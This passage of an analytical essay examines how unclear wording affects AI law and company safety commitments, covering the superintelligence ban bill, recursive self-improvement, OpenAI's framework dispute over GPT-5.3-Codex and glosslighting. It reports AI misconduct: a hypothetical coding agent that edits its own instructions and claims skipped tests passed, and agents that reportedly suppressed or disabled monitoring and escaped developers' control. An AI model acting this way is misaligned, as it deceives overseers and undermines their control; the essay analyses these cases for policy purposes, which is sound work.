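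Even the narrower wording leaves unclear whether "human" means an average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. This matters because a model may beat the first at chemistry and lose badly to the third. Someone would also have to list the domains before anyone could say what "most" of them were. The second half of the definition is closer to the sponsors' stated aim of stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). But no laboratory can safely run a full test of whether a system could disempower humanity.

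According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would direct a government testing programme to assess superintelligence. The bill defines the term partly by the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. An imprecise definition does less harm here than in a law that uses it to decide who goes to prison, because this bill uses it to decide what officials study.

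### The precursor traits

The Sanders and Casar bill also includes a temporary pause and a ban on "precursors". The pause would cover systems whose training took 10^25 operations or more, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. The EU uses the same threshold, but Heron's developer would owe extra duties there, while under this bill it would have to stop work. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above that threshold.

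The ban on precursors goes further because it doesn't depend on compute. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include bypassing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and self-modification. The bill would ban developing, possessing or funding a system with even one of these characteristics, or deploying it internally or externally.

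Del Schlangen objects in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill would outlaw AI that companies sell today. His best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, in which they said that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", two of the listed traits. He adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The maximum is 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

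Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He is right about the pause, which has a compute threshold, but this doesn't address an objection about the precursor traits. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives a more direct reply. It credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the point that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

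That is a fair defence of an imprecise category in a licensing law, where a regulator interprets the words before anyone is punished. It is less convincing for a criminal law, because people need to know beforehand what the law forbids.

The sponsors may also want the bill to cover current systems, since they cite those systems' abilities as the reason to act. But the bill would let companies build and sell advanced AI after the pause if they obtained a charter from the new department. If every leading model already has a banned trait, the department would have little left to charter. American courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a law with no effect, so a judge might read the traits more narrowly than Schlangen does.

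Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes the opposite complaint about an earlier proposal for an international ban, arguing that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist". Legislatures can, however, ban things before anyone makes them. The two complaints are also compatible, because superintelligence may not exist even though systems with the precursor traits do.

### A coding agent under the bill

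Suppose an AI company gives its coding agent a week to speed up the software that trains the company's next model. The agent rewrites the code, runs 40 experiments, and edits the file of standing instructions it reads at the start of each session. It then reports that all the tests passed, although it skipped two.

| Trait | What the agent did | Does it have the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Did the engineering and the experiments, while staff chose the goal | Probably |
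| Modifying its own functions | Changed its instructions but not its weights | Yes, if the instructions are part of the system |
| Deceiving humans | Reported tests that it had not run | Yes, unless deception requires intent |
| Hacking into computers | Nothing of the kind | Yes, if it could do so when told to |
| Helping to design weapons | Nothing; it refuses such requests | Unclear, because a refusal may only hide the ability |

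One "yes" is enough for the ban to apply. The word "capacity" matters because it refers to what the agent could do under other instructions rather than what it did that week. The bill also covers possession, so a hobbyist who had downloaded a similar model could be breaking the law too.

"Greatly accelerate" has no numerical threshold, but Anthropic's safety framework sets one for a similar phrase, "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold requires overall progress, observed or expected, at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI must plausibly be the cause.

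METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The company said the same in a securities filing on 10 November, but based this on expected rather than observed progress. A prosecutor could argue that a speed-up the company itself calls dramatic must count as great. The company could answer that METR measured the combined effect of many agents, staff and chips, whereas the bill concerns the capacity of one system.

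### Recursive self-improvement

The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it. The phrase generally means that AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. This can happen without an "intelligence explosion", though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes an intelligence explosion as years of progress taking place in months or less.

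Whether it leads to one depends largely on what Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call the returns to software research. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research it does each month rises in step with the quality of the software, and one doubling has just taken 12 months:

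- If r is 2, the next doubling takes about 8.5 months and the one after that takes 6.
- If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months.
- If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes 24 months and the one after that takes 48.

AI builds better AI in all three cases, but only the first leads to an intelligence explosion. A law against recursive self-improvement in the literal sense would ban all three.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws more distinctions that people often miss. He separates delegating a task to AI from automating it, and automating tasks from automating a whole process, and he argues that neither kind of automation guarantees faster progress. He was responding to a chart in which Anthropic reported that its AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. The chart's highest level of automation was still at 0%.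 Narayanan expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, which would slow the process down and help them stay in control of it. Patel, who expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into a single year, disagrees with Narayanan more about what will happen than about what the words mean.

Narayanan thinks "full" recursive self-improvement, meaning a closed loop without people, is a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. Casar now wants a shorter bill in the next Congress that deals only with recursive self-improvement. The coding agent that spent a week on training software would probably be illegal if the bill's drafters reuse the first precursor trait, but it would be legal if they ban only the closed loop, because staff chose its goal.

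The narrower ban would be easier for today's companies to obey, but also easier to evade. A company could pay one employee to press "approve" before each new model began training, and automate everything else. The drafters would have to say how much the employee must understand, and how much power to refuse they must have, to count as part of the loop.

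## Disputes over the wording of company safety commitments

Companies write their own safety commitments, whereas legislators write laws for others to obey. When the wording of a commitment turns out to be unclear, the company that wrote it is usually the first to interpret it. Three such commitments led to public disputes in 2025 and 2026, over the words "deploying", "frontier model" and "in conjunction with".

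### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

Google was one of the 16 companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments in May 2024. In the copy on AGORA, three passages matter for the release of a new model:

- The companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models or systems at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system".
- They agreed to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".
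- They agreed to provide "public transparency" about how they carried out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

The companies' safety frameworks were due by the next AI summit, in France, but the text gives no deadline for a report on any particular model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling the release "experimental". About three weeks later, it published a six-page model card, a document that describes a model and how its developer tested it. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

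The accusation makes most sense if one reads the three passages together. A company that must assess a model before deploying it, and be open about the assessment, should have something to show the public at release. People who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks had no model card. A more literal reading favours Google, because the companies promised to do the assessment before deployment, not to publish it by then. Google could have finished every test on 24 March, published nothing until April and still have kept that promise.

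The label "experimental" is a weaker defense for Google. The commitments do not mention experimental releases. They also do not define "deploy", but nearly every definition that researchers and legislators have adopted covers a model that anyone can use. The exception for risk and commercial secrets does not explain the delay either, since the information in the April model card would hardly have been more dangerous or more secret in March. The companies had also agreed to explain publicly when and why their approach changed, so if Google wanted to publish model cards late for experimental releases, it could have announced that policy beforehand.

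Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, because the commitments are voluntary and provide for no judge or penalty. They ask companies to share more sensitive details privately with "trusted actors", including their home governments. Google has its headquarters in the United States, so its home government is the US government. That gave the British lawmakers no special claim to those details, even though their government had announced the commitments.

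The timing has been uncertain since the companies signed, which makes an outright breach hard to prove. The meaning of "deploying" is also unclear in borderline cases, but a model open to the whole public is not one of them. Treating the March release as something short of deployment would be a narrow reading adopted after the fact.

### GPT-4.1 and the promise to report on frontier models

OpenAI's promise to publish safety findings appears in two documents from April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would continue to publish them "with each frontier model release". In the framework itself, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised information about "major deployments", including which tests it had run, the model's results in each category of dangerous capability, and its reasons for deploying the model.

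The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

Whether OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model depends on the definition. The claim fits the definition in the Seoul commitments if GPT-4.1 fell short of the company's best reasoning models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives two of those models, o1 and o3, as its examples of frontier models. But under the 12-month test of the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped to found, GPT-4.1 only had to beat models from April 2024 or earlier to count as a frontier model, and it very probably did.

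OpenAI's past practice also gave reason to expect a report on GPT-4.1. The company listed six releases for which it had already published findings, including o3-mini, a smaller model, and Operator, an agent that uses a web browser.

OpenAI's framework applies to any new deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. The company could have made a better argument by saying that GPT-4.1 had no such chance, but outsiders would then have wanted to see the kind of test results that a safety report contains.

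OpenAI never published the report, and no American law required one at the time. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. California's SB 53 has since taken part of that decision away from companies because it defines a frontier model by its training compute.

The meaning of "frontier model" was unclear well before GPT-4.1, so OpenAI could exclude that model without stretching the term. The bigger problem was that OpenAI had made the promise without defining the term or letting anyone else decide doubtful cases, and the public could not know how large the exception was until the company used it.

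### How SB 53 turned frameworks into legal duties

In 2025 Google and OpenAI risked little more than embarrassment in disputes over their safety commitments. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, though they may still change them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, and that penalties could run into millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the requirement as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

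SB 53 gives legal force to the wording of companies' own safety frameworks. If a company and the state disagree about the meaning of "deploy" in SB 53, a judge can turn to the statute's definition, but a dispute over a phrase in a framework requires the judge to interpret the company's document. OpenAI wrote its 2025 framework before SB 53 became law.

OpenAI's framework and SB 53 also differ on the scale of harm. The framework focuses on "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53 sets a far lower threshold for catastrophic risk. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would meet SB 53's threshold but fall below the level of harm the framework targets, although OpenAI notes that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms.

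Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argued that the framework's wording does not commit the company to any particular practice for reducing risk. Parts of the text support this reading, since they allow OpenAI's leadership to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, act without it and accept "any residual risks". But some entries are firmer and use the word "require", and one of these led to the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53.

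### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

The framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For each level, a table describes the risk in one column and the safeguards in the next.

For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misuse before external release. It also requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meant to stop the model from causing severe harm on its own. The entry sets no other condition.

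The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, where OpenAI warned that a model able to get around its sandboxes and monitoring, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with it, describes many safeguards against misuse by hackers but does not claim to meet the framework's standard for safeguards against misalignment in internal use. OpenAI added a note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require these safeguards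 only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

| | Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment | When it uses a model rated High in cybersecurity internally on a large scale | Only when such a model also has long-range autonomy |
| Role of "in conjunction with" | Describes a risk | Limits a requirement |
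| Evidence that a model lacks autonomy | Evaluations of long-range autonomy | Proxy tests, because OpenAI had no robust evaluations |
| Oversight of internal use | One accepted safeguard is oversight that detects and prevents harm | Monitoring after the event, which OpenAI said would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report |

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore possibly the law. It argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the relevant autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous rather than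 admitting that it hadn't followed its plan.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

The disputed entry concerns internal use, although press coverage linked the dispute to the public release. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI needed the safeguards as soon as its staff began using the model on a large scale, which may have been before 5 February. The framework doesn't define "large-scale" either.

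### What each reading required

In most situations the two readings lead to nearly the same result. If a model rated High in cybersecurity is clearly capable of long-range autonomy, OpenAI needs safeguards against misalignment under both. If the model clearly isn't, OpenAI's reading imposes no duty, while the Midas Project's imposes one that is easy to meet. This is because the framework lets the company satisfy the standard by establishing one or more of five claims about the model:

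- it cannot carry out tasks autonomously;
- it consistently applies human values;
- it consistently follows instructions that rule out severe harm;
- people and other AI systems reliably oversee it;
- the system around it leaves it no means of causing the harm.

The readings differ most when nobody can tell how autonomous a model is. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI then can't rely on the claim about autonomy and has to establish a different claim, while on OpenAI's reading it can go ahead until evidence of autonomy appears.

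GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model. OpenAI acknowledged that it had neither robust evaluations of long-range autonomy nor a settled threshold for it, and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Other evidence in the system card was mixed. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, saw the model still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular.

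Apollo Research found that the model was better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research when told to, and warned that such gains could weaken arguments that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm. OpenAI made this kind of argument about autonomy. But Apollo's tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide sabotage in a real workplace.

OpenAI treated uncertainty differently in its two decisions about GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but gave it that rating as a precaution because it "cannot rule out the possibility". For autonomy, it relied on not yet having evidence that the model had that ability. If OpenAI had taken the same precaution for autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

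### Whether the framework was ambiguous

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the neighbouring column. The only misalignment risk described there for a High model involves long-range autonomy, so a model without that ability would seem not to need the safeguard.

Another table calls for a misalignment report when a model with long-range autonomy is rated High or Critical in any category. If a High cybersecurity rating alone already required safeguards against misalignment, this entry would add little for cybersecurity. The Midas Project could answer that the entry still adds something for biology and chemistry, where a High rating alone does not require those safeguards.

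The best evidence of how people read the wording before the dispute is *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 forum post by a critic of OpenAI who had no stake in it. The post lists safeguards against misalignment among the consequences of a High rating in cybersecurity, qualified by "probably", which is close to the Midas Project's reading. But it also says that long-range autonomy "may be the crucial capability for triggering misalignment safeguards" and calls the framework unclear on the point. Calvin's view that the wording was unambiguous is therefore a little too strong.

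The ambiguity does not excuse OpenAI, however. On the plainest reading of the entry, a High rating is enough to require safeguards, and OpenAI announced its narrower reading only in the document that accompanied the release. It could have amended the framework in January, when SB 53 took effect. The wording was already unclear, but OpenAI chose the reading that favoured it, when the other would have required safeguards it had not shown it had.

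A court might be less generous. In contract cases, judges often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it, because that party could have made it clear. A safety framework isn't a contract, and OpenAI could reply that a company should not be penalized for breaking an unclear rule. That argument usually draws sympathy, but less so when the defendant wrote the rule.

### The Attorney General and the next framework

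California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, enforces the state's AI laws. In February his office would not say whether it was investigating OpenAI, and no public ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex is known to have followed.

Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November concerns the Hugging Face break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the lawsuit alleges public nuisance and breaches of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint at length. Neither article mentions SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, since California courts generally allow a claim of "unlawful" practices to rest on a breach of another statute.

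The suit makes OpenAI's wording a legal matter even without SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges the company's promises about safety and security are deceptive. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement is usually considered deceptive if it is likely to mislead the public, so a private "intended meaning" that the public could not have known is a poor defence. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the break-in.

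The complaint may lead to another argument about definitions. Xinhua reports that it alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The number of incidents depends on what counts as losing control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, defines loss-of-control risks broadly enough to include a model evading its developer's controls. If OpenAI argued that some of the incidents were minor lapses, the state could cite that definition in response.

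The break-in is also relevant to the February dispute, because the disputed safeguards were meant for models that get around OpenAI's controls from inside the company. Boone notes that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents deployed internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. These events show that the risk was more than theoretical, though they do not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous or that the safeguards would have stopped later models.

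In February, OpenAI said it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. It was preparing another version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By then it had to interpret a more serious passage in the 2025 text, which says that once a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. eWeek reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning. If the 2025 text still applied, whether that pause was enough depends on whether "further development" means one training run, all work on the model, or work on its successors as well.

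## Confusion, real disagreement and deliberate vagueness

If OpenAI simply drafted its framework carelessly, clearer wording would have prevented the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. Clearer wording would have helped less if OpenAI and its critics really disagreed about how much caution a poorly understood model calls for. If OpenAI wanted to keep its options open, it had no reason to write more clearly. Confusion, real disagreement and self-interest can all contribute to the same dispute, but better definitions mainly help with confusion.

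### What researchers and policy documents mean by "AI"

The term "AI" has caused confusion. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, surveyed AI researchers twice in 2019 and compared their answers with 40 policy documents. They sorted definitions using a scheme from Russell and Norvig's textbook. It separates definitions that compare machines with people (for example, "making computers do things that require intelligence when done by humans") from those that use an ideal standard, such as reasoning correctly or achieving a set goal.

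| What Krafft and colleagues examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Definitions that 18 of the 98 researchers in the first survey wrote themselves | 72% used an ideal standard |
| Choices among four sample definitions by the 86 researchers in the second survey | 65% chose one with an ideal standard |
| Definitions in the policy documents | 57% compared AI with people |
| Policy documents with no definition of AI | 15 of 40 |

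A word count gave a similar result, with "human" appearing in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in the policy documents.

Krafft and colleagues worry that comparing AI with people draws officials' attention to imagined future machines and away from software already in use. In an earlier study, some of them found that city employees did not consider automated licence plate readers to be AI, whereas 80% of the researchers in the first survey did. If a city council ordered its departments to list all their AI systems, staff might in good faith leave those cameras out.

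Researchers and policy documents differ only in tendency, however. About a third of the researchers in the second survey preferred definitions that compare AI with people, and about two in five of the policy definitions did not make that comparison. Companies and campaign groups wrote some of the documents, so they are an imperfect guide to what legislators think. Krafft and colleagues also didn't test whether documents that compare AI with people actually pay less attention to existing software. That concern is also weaker now than it was in 2019, when a machine that could hold a conversation like a person was still mostly hypothetical.

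### Whether the label changes people's judgement

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested the effect of labels in two online experiments with members of the public, most of them in Britain. In the first, 397 people each rated one of ten terms, with no other description of the system. Their ratings put "artificial intelligence" as more complex than an "automated system" and harder for humans to control than a "computer program". The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, but only 11% for complexity. The term made no significant difference to whether people thought the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.

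In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which a manager or an automatic system either assigned maintenance work to a factory worker or graded a call centre worker's calls. Only the name of the decision-maker varied within each story. Overall, people rated decisions by "an algorithm" or "a sophisticated statistical model" as fairer than those by "artificial intelligence", and trusted them more. But of the six system names, "sophisticated statistical model" had the best ratings for grading calls and the worst for assigning maintenance, so a term that reassures people in one setting may not do so in another. A longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just showed no effect of the label.

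The participants knew almost nothing about the system except its name. A legislator who has read a briefing knows more, so the label probably matters less to them. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, which may have changed what people associate with "AI".

There is less evidence about officials. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed the 18 reports published by American state AI committees. Some reports never defined AI, and many used words such as "high-risk", "misuse" or "transparency" without explaining what they covered. One recommended that the state "enact legal protections against misuse of AI". Migineishvili and colleagues attribute such generic advice largely to unclear definitions.

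They may be right, but a committee whose members disagreed, or that didn't want to limit the legislature's options, could have written the same sentence. Some committees also knew about the problem. The Colorado committee noted that the state's law needed a more specific definition of "consequential decisions", and part of the Oregon committee's job was to examine AI terms for use in legislation. It isn't possible to tell from the other reports alone why they were vague, though interviews with committee members might help explain it.

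### Naming the system instead

One remedy for confusion is to avoid the broadest words. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) urge researchers and officials to say exactly which kind of system they mean. "Military AI", for example, can mean a program that recommends targets or a language model that helps staff search policy documents. The fear that the first will lead to more civilian deaths hardly applies to the second.

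One risk of the document search is itself a problem of overloaded terms. Wood and colleagues warn that a language model that rewrites a legal text may replace a term with one that has a similar meaning in ordinary English but not in law. A soldier who relied on the new wording could break the rule without knowing it.

Naming the system would have prevented some of the confusion that Krafft and colleagues found, since "licence plate readers" is clearer than "AI". But even a precise description of the technology would not clarify "deployment" or "safety". Wood and colleagues also accept that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on its context and limits than on the system itself. Legislators still need some general categories, because a law that covered only large language models might miss whatever replaces them.

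### A test for merely verbal disputes

More precise language will end an argument only if the argument was about words. *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) begins with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always facing him from the other side. Has the man gone round the squirrel? He has been to the north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it. People who agree on these facts can disagree only about what "go round" means.

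Chalmers proposes a test for less obvious cases:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word that the two sides still disagree about, and not just because of its wording. Settling it should also settle the original dispute, without first settling what the banned word means.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal, and the two sides can argue about that sentence instead. If there isn't, they were probably arguing only about the word.

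The test can fail for very basic words. If a language had only one moral term, such as "good", banning that term would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement.

Suppose Ruth and Omar advise a foundation that has £10 million for "AI safety". Omar wants to spend some of it on biased hiring software, and Ruth objects that this isn't AI safety. The test bans the phrase, so they call work on preventing disasters "catastrophe research" and work on preventing any kind of harm "harm research". They immediately agree that Omar's project is harm research and not catastrophe research. They then compare what they believe:

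| Statement | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software harms people today | Agrees | Agrees |
| AI may escape human control within 20 years | Thinks it likely enough to prepare for | Thinks it very unlikely |
| Research done now would reduce that danger | Agrees | Doubts it |
| The money would prevent most harm if all of it went to catastrophe research | Agrees | Disagrees |

They were really arguing about the last statement, and a definition of "AI safety" can't settle it. They would need evidence about the danger and what research can achieve. Even then, they might disagree about how to weigh a small chance of disaster against certain harm to job applicants.

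Real researchers disagree in much the same way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that their case against a separate field for catastrophes is not merely semantic and would apply whatever the field was called. The first survey by Krafft and colleagues came close to applying Chalmers's test by accident, because its questions named particular dangers without using the word "safety". In that survey, 83% of the researchers agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant issues for AI research and development, and 82% said the same of economic inequality, but only 42% said so of a threat to humanity's existence. Different meanings of "safety" cannot explain that result, though opinions may well have changed since 2019.

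Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that if a philosophical dispute is merely verbal, declaring it over seems to be the right response. That would be poor advice for Ruth and Omar if the foundation's rules restrict the money to "AI safety", because someone then has to decide what the phrase covers. Chalmers makes an exception for laws, contracts and promises, where the meaning of a word may determine whether someone has complied. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex therefore mattered even if it was only about wording. A word can also bring prestige. Lin and colleagues suggest that the severity of the worst possible disasters helped make "AI safety" prominent, so people who work on other harms have a reason to want the label too.

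Chalmers also notes that people can *agree* merely verbally, when they accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. If the governments in Seoul had avoided the word "deploying" and asked each company whether it would assess a model before letting its own staff use it, some might have said no.

### Glosslighting and evidence of intent

Some people benefit when others misunderstand them. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* defines glosslighting as using words that are ambiguous or have been given a technical definition to evoke their familiar meanings, while still being able to claim that only a technical meaning was intended. The name combines "glossary" and "gaslight".

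One of the paper's examples is "reasoning". A well-known study of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, left open whether the network was actually reasoning, although its title says the method "elicits reasoning". Another example is "agent", which can technically mean a program that generates text, uses software tools and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Google describes its agents as pursuing goals and showing "reasoning, planning, and memory". A customer might expect something like a capable employee, and if the product disappoints, the seller can defend it by citing the technical definition.

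The paper's evidence is examples and quotations like these. It does not measure what audiences understood, or how often speakers retreated to the technical meaning when challenged, though that retreat is half of the definition. "Hallucination" is a particularly awkward example. The paper objects that the word suggests a mind that perceives things, but the word also names a fault, which makes it an unlikely choice for promoting a product. A footnote traces its use for errors in text processing back to 1982, decades before companies sold today's chatbots.

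*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* argues that people who give an everyday word a technical meaning are responsible for misunderstandings they could have foreseen, even if they add scare quotes or a footnote. The paper does not claim that every speaker means to mislead. Its standard of responsibility is reasonable and resembles the test for deceptive statements in California's Unfair Competition Law.

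Foreseeability is less useful for explaining why people use misleading words. A scientist who says "reward" at a public hearing out of habit could be glosslighting, and so could an advertiser who chose "agent" because customers would overestimate the product. The paper calls the practice "epistemic manipulation", which most readers will take as an accusation of intent to mislead, though the definition doesn't require it.

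Intent would need other evidence, such as:

- internal messages about how outsiders would understand a term;
- market research, like the experiments by Langer and colleagues, that a company used to pick the most misleading name;
- a broad meaning in a company's advertisements and a narrow one in its court filings at the same time;
- a decision to keep a term after the company's own research had shown that customers misunderstood it.

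California's lawsuit against OpenAI could produce some evidence of this kind, because each side in an American civil case can usually demand relevant documents from the other.

A pattern of self-serving interpretations would be weaker evidence. Honest confusion should produce mistakes in both directions, and in the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's reading always required less of the company. But these are the cases that outsiders complained about, and watchdogs rarely complain when a company does more than it promised. For example, OpenAI's precautionary High rating of GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity caused no scandal.

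Companies can also influence what words mean by supplying the people who explain them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines a US Senate subcommittee's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, where the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that their accounts of AI supported particular kinds of regulation and made the alternatives seem anything from infeasible to anti-American. In New Jersey, Migineishvili and colleagues counted 19 people from industry among the 35 outsiders who informed the state's AI report, and only three from civic groups. Companies therefore had the opportunity to promote meanings that suited them, but any confusion may have been accidental, for example if an engineer at a hearing forgot that senators use "deployment" differently.

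### The case for leaving words vague

Loosely defined words can help people work together. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of a natural history museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Amateur collectors, trappers, biologists and university administrators contributed to the museum for different reasons. Star and Griesemer argued that they could cooperate because they shared "boundary objects", which all the groups could recognise but each could use in its own way. On maps of California, for example, the collectors marked trails and campsites while the biologists marked ecological zones.

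The term "AI safety" may similarly have brought people who worry about unfair lending into the same institutes as people who worry about extinction. Krafft and colleagues also quote the view that the lack of an agreed definition of AI probably helped the field to grow.

Although the museum relied partly on looseness, its director gave collectors exact instructions for recording where and when they caught each animal, because a specimen without those details was of little use to a biologist. People who share a label also risk being excluded when someone defines it. Renaming Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, left bias researchers outside its focus.

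Vague wording can also make an agreement possible. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that organisations often benefit from stating their goals ambiguously, because people with different views can all support them. International negotiators use ambiguity in much the same way. If the governments in Seoul had insisted on an exact definition of "deploying", some companies might have refused to sign, and California's legislators would have had a weaker claim that safety frameworks were already industry practice.

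The drawback is that the signatories may have agreed on very little. Eisenberg himself recognised that ambiguity lets people deny what they seemed to say and can help the powerful stay in power.

Open-ended legal terms can cover events that nobody foresaw. The ban on "unfair" practices in California's Unfair Competition Law is decades older than today's AI agents, yet the state can invoke it over the break-in at Hugging Face. Legislators wrote SB 53 with advanced AI in mind, but its more exact definition of a critical safety incident fits the same event poorly. Defining a term early may also write a mistaken idea of the technology into law.

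But companies may not know what an open term requires until a court decides, perhaps years after they acted. Large companies can pay lawyers to predict the ruling, while a small one may give up a lawful project to be safe. Open terms also need someone with the authority to interpret them. Judges interpret "unfair" in California's statute, but nobody has the authority to interpret "deploying" in the Seoul commitments.

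## How standards bodies and governments have tried to fix definitions

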